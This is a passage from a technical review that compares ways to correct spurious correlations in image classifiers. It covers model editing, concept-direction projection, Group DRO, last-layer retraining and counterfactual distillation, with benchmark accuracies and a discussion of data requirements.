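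| Group DRO | Yes | Every combination of class and feature | Yes, for all training images | None if training from scratch | Full training, often several times |
| Background swapping | Only that it involves the background | Training set, with the object marked in a few hundred images | No | None | Training a detector and a new classifier |
| Counterfactual distillation | No | Training set, plus a teacher to judge generated images | No | All weights | Generating images and retraining, repeatedly |
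| Vision-language alignment | No, but someone must describe each class | Training set, with 256 to 1,024 images sent to the language model | No | All weights | Language-model queries and fine-tuning |

Labels for the spurious feature are often the hardest thing to obtain. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to get them automatically by grouping a classifier's heat maps, but this worked poorly for complex features and very rare combinations. They also found that the designer can't reliably choose a method's settings when few validation images break the correlation. Editing has the same problem, because someone has to choose the layer and the step size.

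### Comparisons on the same data

In the most direct comparison between retraining and deletion, Bender and colleagues tested projection (P-ClArC), last-layer retraining and Group DRO on the same images, with perfect labels for the spurious feature. Four of the five tasks had 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between label and spurious feature. With balanced classes, the two disagree in only about 20 of those images. The score is average accuracy over the four combinations of label and spurious feature, so a classifier that uses only the spurious feature gets 50%.

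Projection clearly outscored the other two methods on two tasks with artificial spurious features. On grey squares against a background of varying brightness, it scored 78.6%, compared with 61.3% for Group DRO and 52.1% for last-layer retraining. On smiling faces with a copyright tag, projection scored 65.9%, Group DRO 56.3% and last-layer retraining 53.0%. Last-layer retraining was best on hair colour, at 77.5% against 74.4% for projection. On tumour tissue from different hospitals, all three were within a point of each other, and on the follicles Group DRO beat projection by 79.2% to 76.6%.

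So deletion can beat retraining when very few images break the correlation. But Bender and colleagues also tested RR-ClArC, which uses the same kind of direction in a different way. Instead of deleting the direction $v$, it fine-tunes the network with the added penalty

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

which discourages the model head $\tilde f$ from responding to changes along $v$. RR-ClArC matched projection on the squares and beat it on the other four tasks, by 9 points on tumour tissue and by 3 or less elsewhere except on the follicles, where the margin was 3.2. It needed an extensive search for good settings. The case for deletion over retraining is therefore weaker than the case for using a concept direction over simply rebalancing the data.

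The projection results may involve some retraining. Delzer and Bender fine-tuned their networks after projection, and if the 2025 benchmark did the same, it didn't test deletion alone.

Counterfactual distillation had the best score on every task except tumour tissue, where RR-ClArC scored higher. However, it used different data from the other methods, with no labels for the spurious feature but a teacher network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. Delzer and Bender also found counterfactual distillation the most consistently effective method, though Bender helped to devise it.

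The comparisons in earlier sections are less even because one method had information that the other lacked. The edits by Santurkar and colleagues used $C$ in addition to the exemplars used for fine-tuning, the single-weight edit relied on thousands of background labels, and the fine-tuned model that beat the volunteers' pruning used images from the new environment.

### Scarce data and many classes

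The strongest argument for editing is that it can work from a single exemplar. Background swapping weakens this argument, because a few hours of marking images can replace the missing photographs. But background swapping requires the training set, so editing may still be the only practical choice for a user who has only the network.

The other argument for editing is that one edit can help many classes. Retraining benchmarks hardly test this, because most have only two classes, but it could matter a great deal in a network with 1,000. In such a network, a single spurious feature that is either present or absent would give last-layer retraining 2,000 combinations of class and feature to balance. Counterfactual distillation changes images from one class into another, and 1,000 classes allow 999,000 such changes. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this could quickly become infeasible.

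### Unknown and multiple faults

Some forms of retraining have a clear advantage over editing when nobody knows what is wrong with the classifier. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO do not, because someone must first identify the spurious feature, as with editing. Automatic feature reweighting avoids this requirement by giving more weight to images that the original classifier gets wrong, but in Roder and Schweighofer's comparison it reached only 78.6% on Waterbirds, 12 points below last-layer retraining. Counterfactual distillation is more promising. It improved accuracy even when Bender and colleagues removed the correlation they had introduced, which suggests that it also corrected faults they hadn't introduced.

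Balancing is harder with several spurious features, because $K$ classes and $m$ features that are each present or absent give $K\cdot2^m$ combinations. Two classes and three features give 16. Bender and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem because it can generate a different change for each feature, but their benchmark varied only one feature at a time. The UrbanCars experiment, which removed two features in turn, provides at least some evidence that deletion can handle more than one.

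None of these studies compares a rank-one edit with last-layer retraining on the same network and images. Background swapping would make this comparison easy to set up, because two pictures of the same car in different surroundings can serve as an exemplar for the edit or as two labelled images for retraining. Researchers could make the pairs from a few classes, tune both methods on the same validation images, and compare them on the other classes.
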